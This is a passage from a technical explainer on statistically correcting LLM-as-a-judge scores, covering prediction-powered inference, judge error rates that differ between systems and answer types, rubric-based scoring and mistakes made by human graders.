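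The figures of 36 and 40 are too optimistic in practice, because a judge this good would make only about one mistake in 40 answers, which is too few to estimate its error rates. A random sample of 200 is a more sensible starting point. With prediction-powered inference, it would give an interval of about 2 points either way for the best judge in the table and 4.5 for the next one. A tester can then grade more answers if the interval is too wide for the decision at hand.

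### Error rates that differ between systems

Prediction-powered inference requires people to grade new answers for every system, while the correction formula can sometimes reuse old error rates. Suppose a tester measures Gemma's errors on the system with 60% accuracy, where it scores 6 points too high, and then has it grade a new system with a true accuracy of 80%. If Gemma's error rates are the same on both systems, it gives the new one a score of 83%. The formula corrects this to 80%, but subtracting the old 6-point difference gives 77%.

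Unfortunately, the error rates are often different. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate. The table shows the estimated difference with Mistral Large as judge:

| Method | Gemma minus Qwen | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
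| Formula, same error rates for both | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Formula, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference, separate samples | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates gave a much worse result than leaving them uncorrected. Sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, so the judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Prediction-powered inference identified the better model but overestimated its lead, and even this method's interval missed the true value.

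Shared error rates also gave misleading results on mathematics questions, where the judges were better than this extremely poor one. The two models were nearly tied, but the formula gave Qwen a lead of 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other, and both intervals excluded zero. The judges' quality did not differ significantly between the two models, so checking for such a difference would not have revealed the problem.

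Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each system, with intervals, before using the same estimates for all systems. Sharing estimates is wrong if the rates clearly differ between systems, and may be wrong even if they don't, especially when the systems are close.

Even when a correction reduces bias, it can add enough noise to spoil a ranking. Lee and colleagues ranked six chatbots by their win rates on Chatbot Arena, using 10% of the human votes to estimate the error rates. Over 100 random splits of the data, they counted how often the whole ranking was right:

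| Judge | Raw verdicts | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 86% | 46% |

GPT-4.1 already ranked the chatbots well, so the correction mostly added noise. But when 40% of the votes were used to estimate error rates, the correction improved GPT-4.1's result from 61% to 75%.

### Error rates that differ between kinds of answer

Every grading error that Goldie and colleagues found in mathematics involved units. A judge's error rates from that test would therefore be misleading for a test where units are more or less common.

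The LoCoMo judge is a more serious example, because it accepted 63% of vague wrong answers but only 11% of specific ones. In the earlier example of two systems that each got 60 of 100 questions right, it accepted 17.5% of the wrong answers from the system with mostly specific mistakes. A tester who used that rate to correct the other system's 82.5% would get:

(0.825 + 0.825 − 1) / (1 + 0.825 − 1) ≈ 79%

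This is still 19 points too high, because the judge actually accepted 56% of that system's wrong answers.

The tester could instead estimate separate error rates for different kinds of answer, such as short and long ones, correct each group's score and then combine the corrected scores. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes a statistical model in which the judge's error rates can vary between groups in a similar way. But each group needs enough human grades, and the tester has to know which differences matter. Having people grade a fresh random sample of each system's answers is safer, because the sample contains that system's own mix of mistakes.

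The judge also has to grade the human-graded sample in the same way as it grades the other answers. If the tester changes the judge's version or prompt, or takes a majority vote instead of a single verdict, the judge's error rates may change too. The tester can still reuse the human grades by running the new procedure on the same sample.

### Correcting scores on a scale

In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organization RAND, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) compared judges with experts on four benchmarks covering persuasive essays, two kinds of biology task and attempts to make a model produce harmful content. The judges scored each answer with a rubric, without reference answers.

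The report tested five ways of setting up a judge, including having a model rewrite the instructions and splitting the rubric into separate criteria. Giving the judge a single rubric worked best, reducing the average gap between judge and expert scores, adjusted for each benchmark's scale, by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with baseline judges. Splitting the criteria did consistently worse than simpler methods, so reducing the halo effect this way may make scores less accurate.

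Expert grades like these can also correct a judge's average, because prediction-powered inference works for scores as well as verdicts. Suppose a judge gives 5,000 essays an average of 3.4 on a scale from 1 to 6. Experts give another 200 random essays an average of 3.9, while the judge gives the same 200 an average of 3.3. The corrected average is 3.4 + (3.9 − 3.3) = 4.0.

The tester needs the signed difference to correct a judge's score. The RAND report's main measure, the mean absolute error, ignores whether a score is too high or too low. A judge that scores every essay 0.6 points too low has the same mean absolute error as one that scores half of them 0.6 too low and half 0.6 too high, but only the consistently low judge has a biased average.

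Dev and colleagues also compared the best judge with non-expert graders in a small pilot. In several cases the judge was at least as accurate, at less than a thousandth of the cost. They recommend using judges to replace or assist non-experts, and checking the judges against experts in the subject. Correcting a good judge's score with non-expert grades could make that score less accurate.

### When the human graders are wrong

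All these methods treat the human grades as correct. Suppose a flawless judge grades a system whose true accuracy is 90%, and the human graders each make random mistakes on 5% of answers. That error rate could produce the level of agreement among NVIDIA's trained graders. The human graders will accept 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 86% of the answers, so both the correction formula and prediction-powered inference will change the judge's correct score of 90% to 86%. A larger sample would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this error.

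Having several people grade each answer and discuss their disagreements reduces random mistakes. If they disagree because the grading rules are unclear, the tester first has to decide what counts as correct. Lee and colleagues assume that people agree or that a fixed procedure settles their disagreements, and leave other cases to future work.

People can also make the same mistakes as the judge. If the reference omits a correct answer and both rely only on the reference, both will probably reject that answer, and the sample won't reveal the error. Graders who are meant to measure factual accuracy, rather than agreement with the reference, need to look up the facts themselves.
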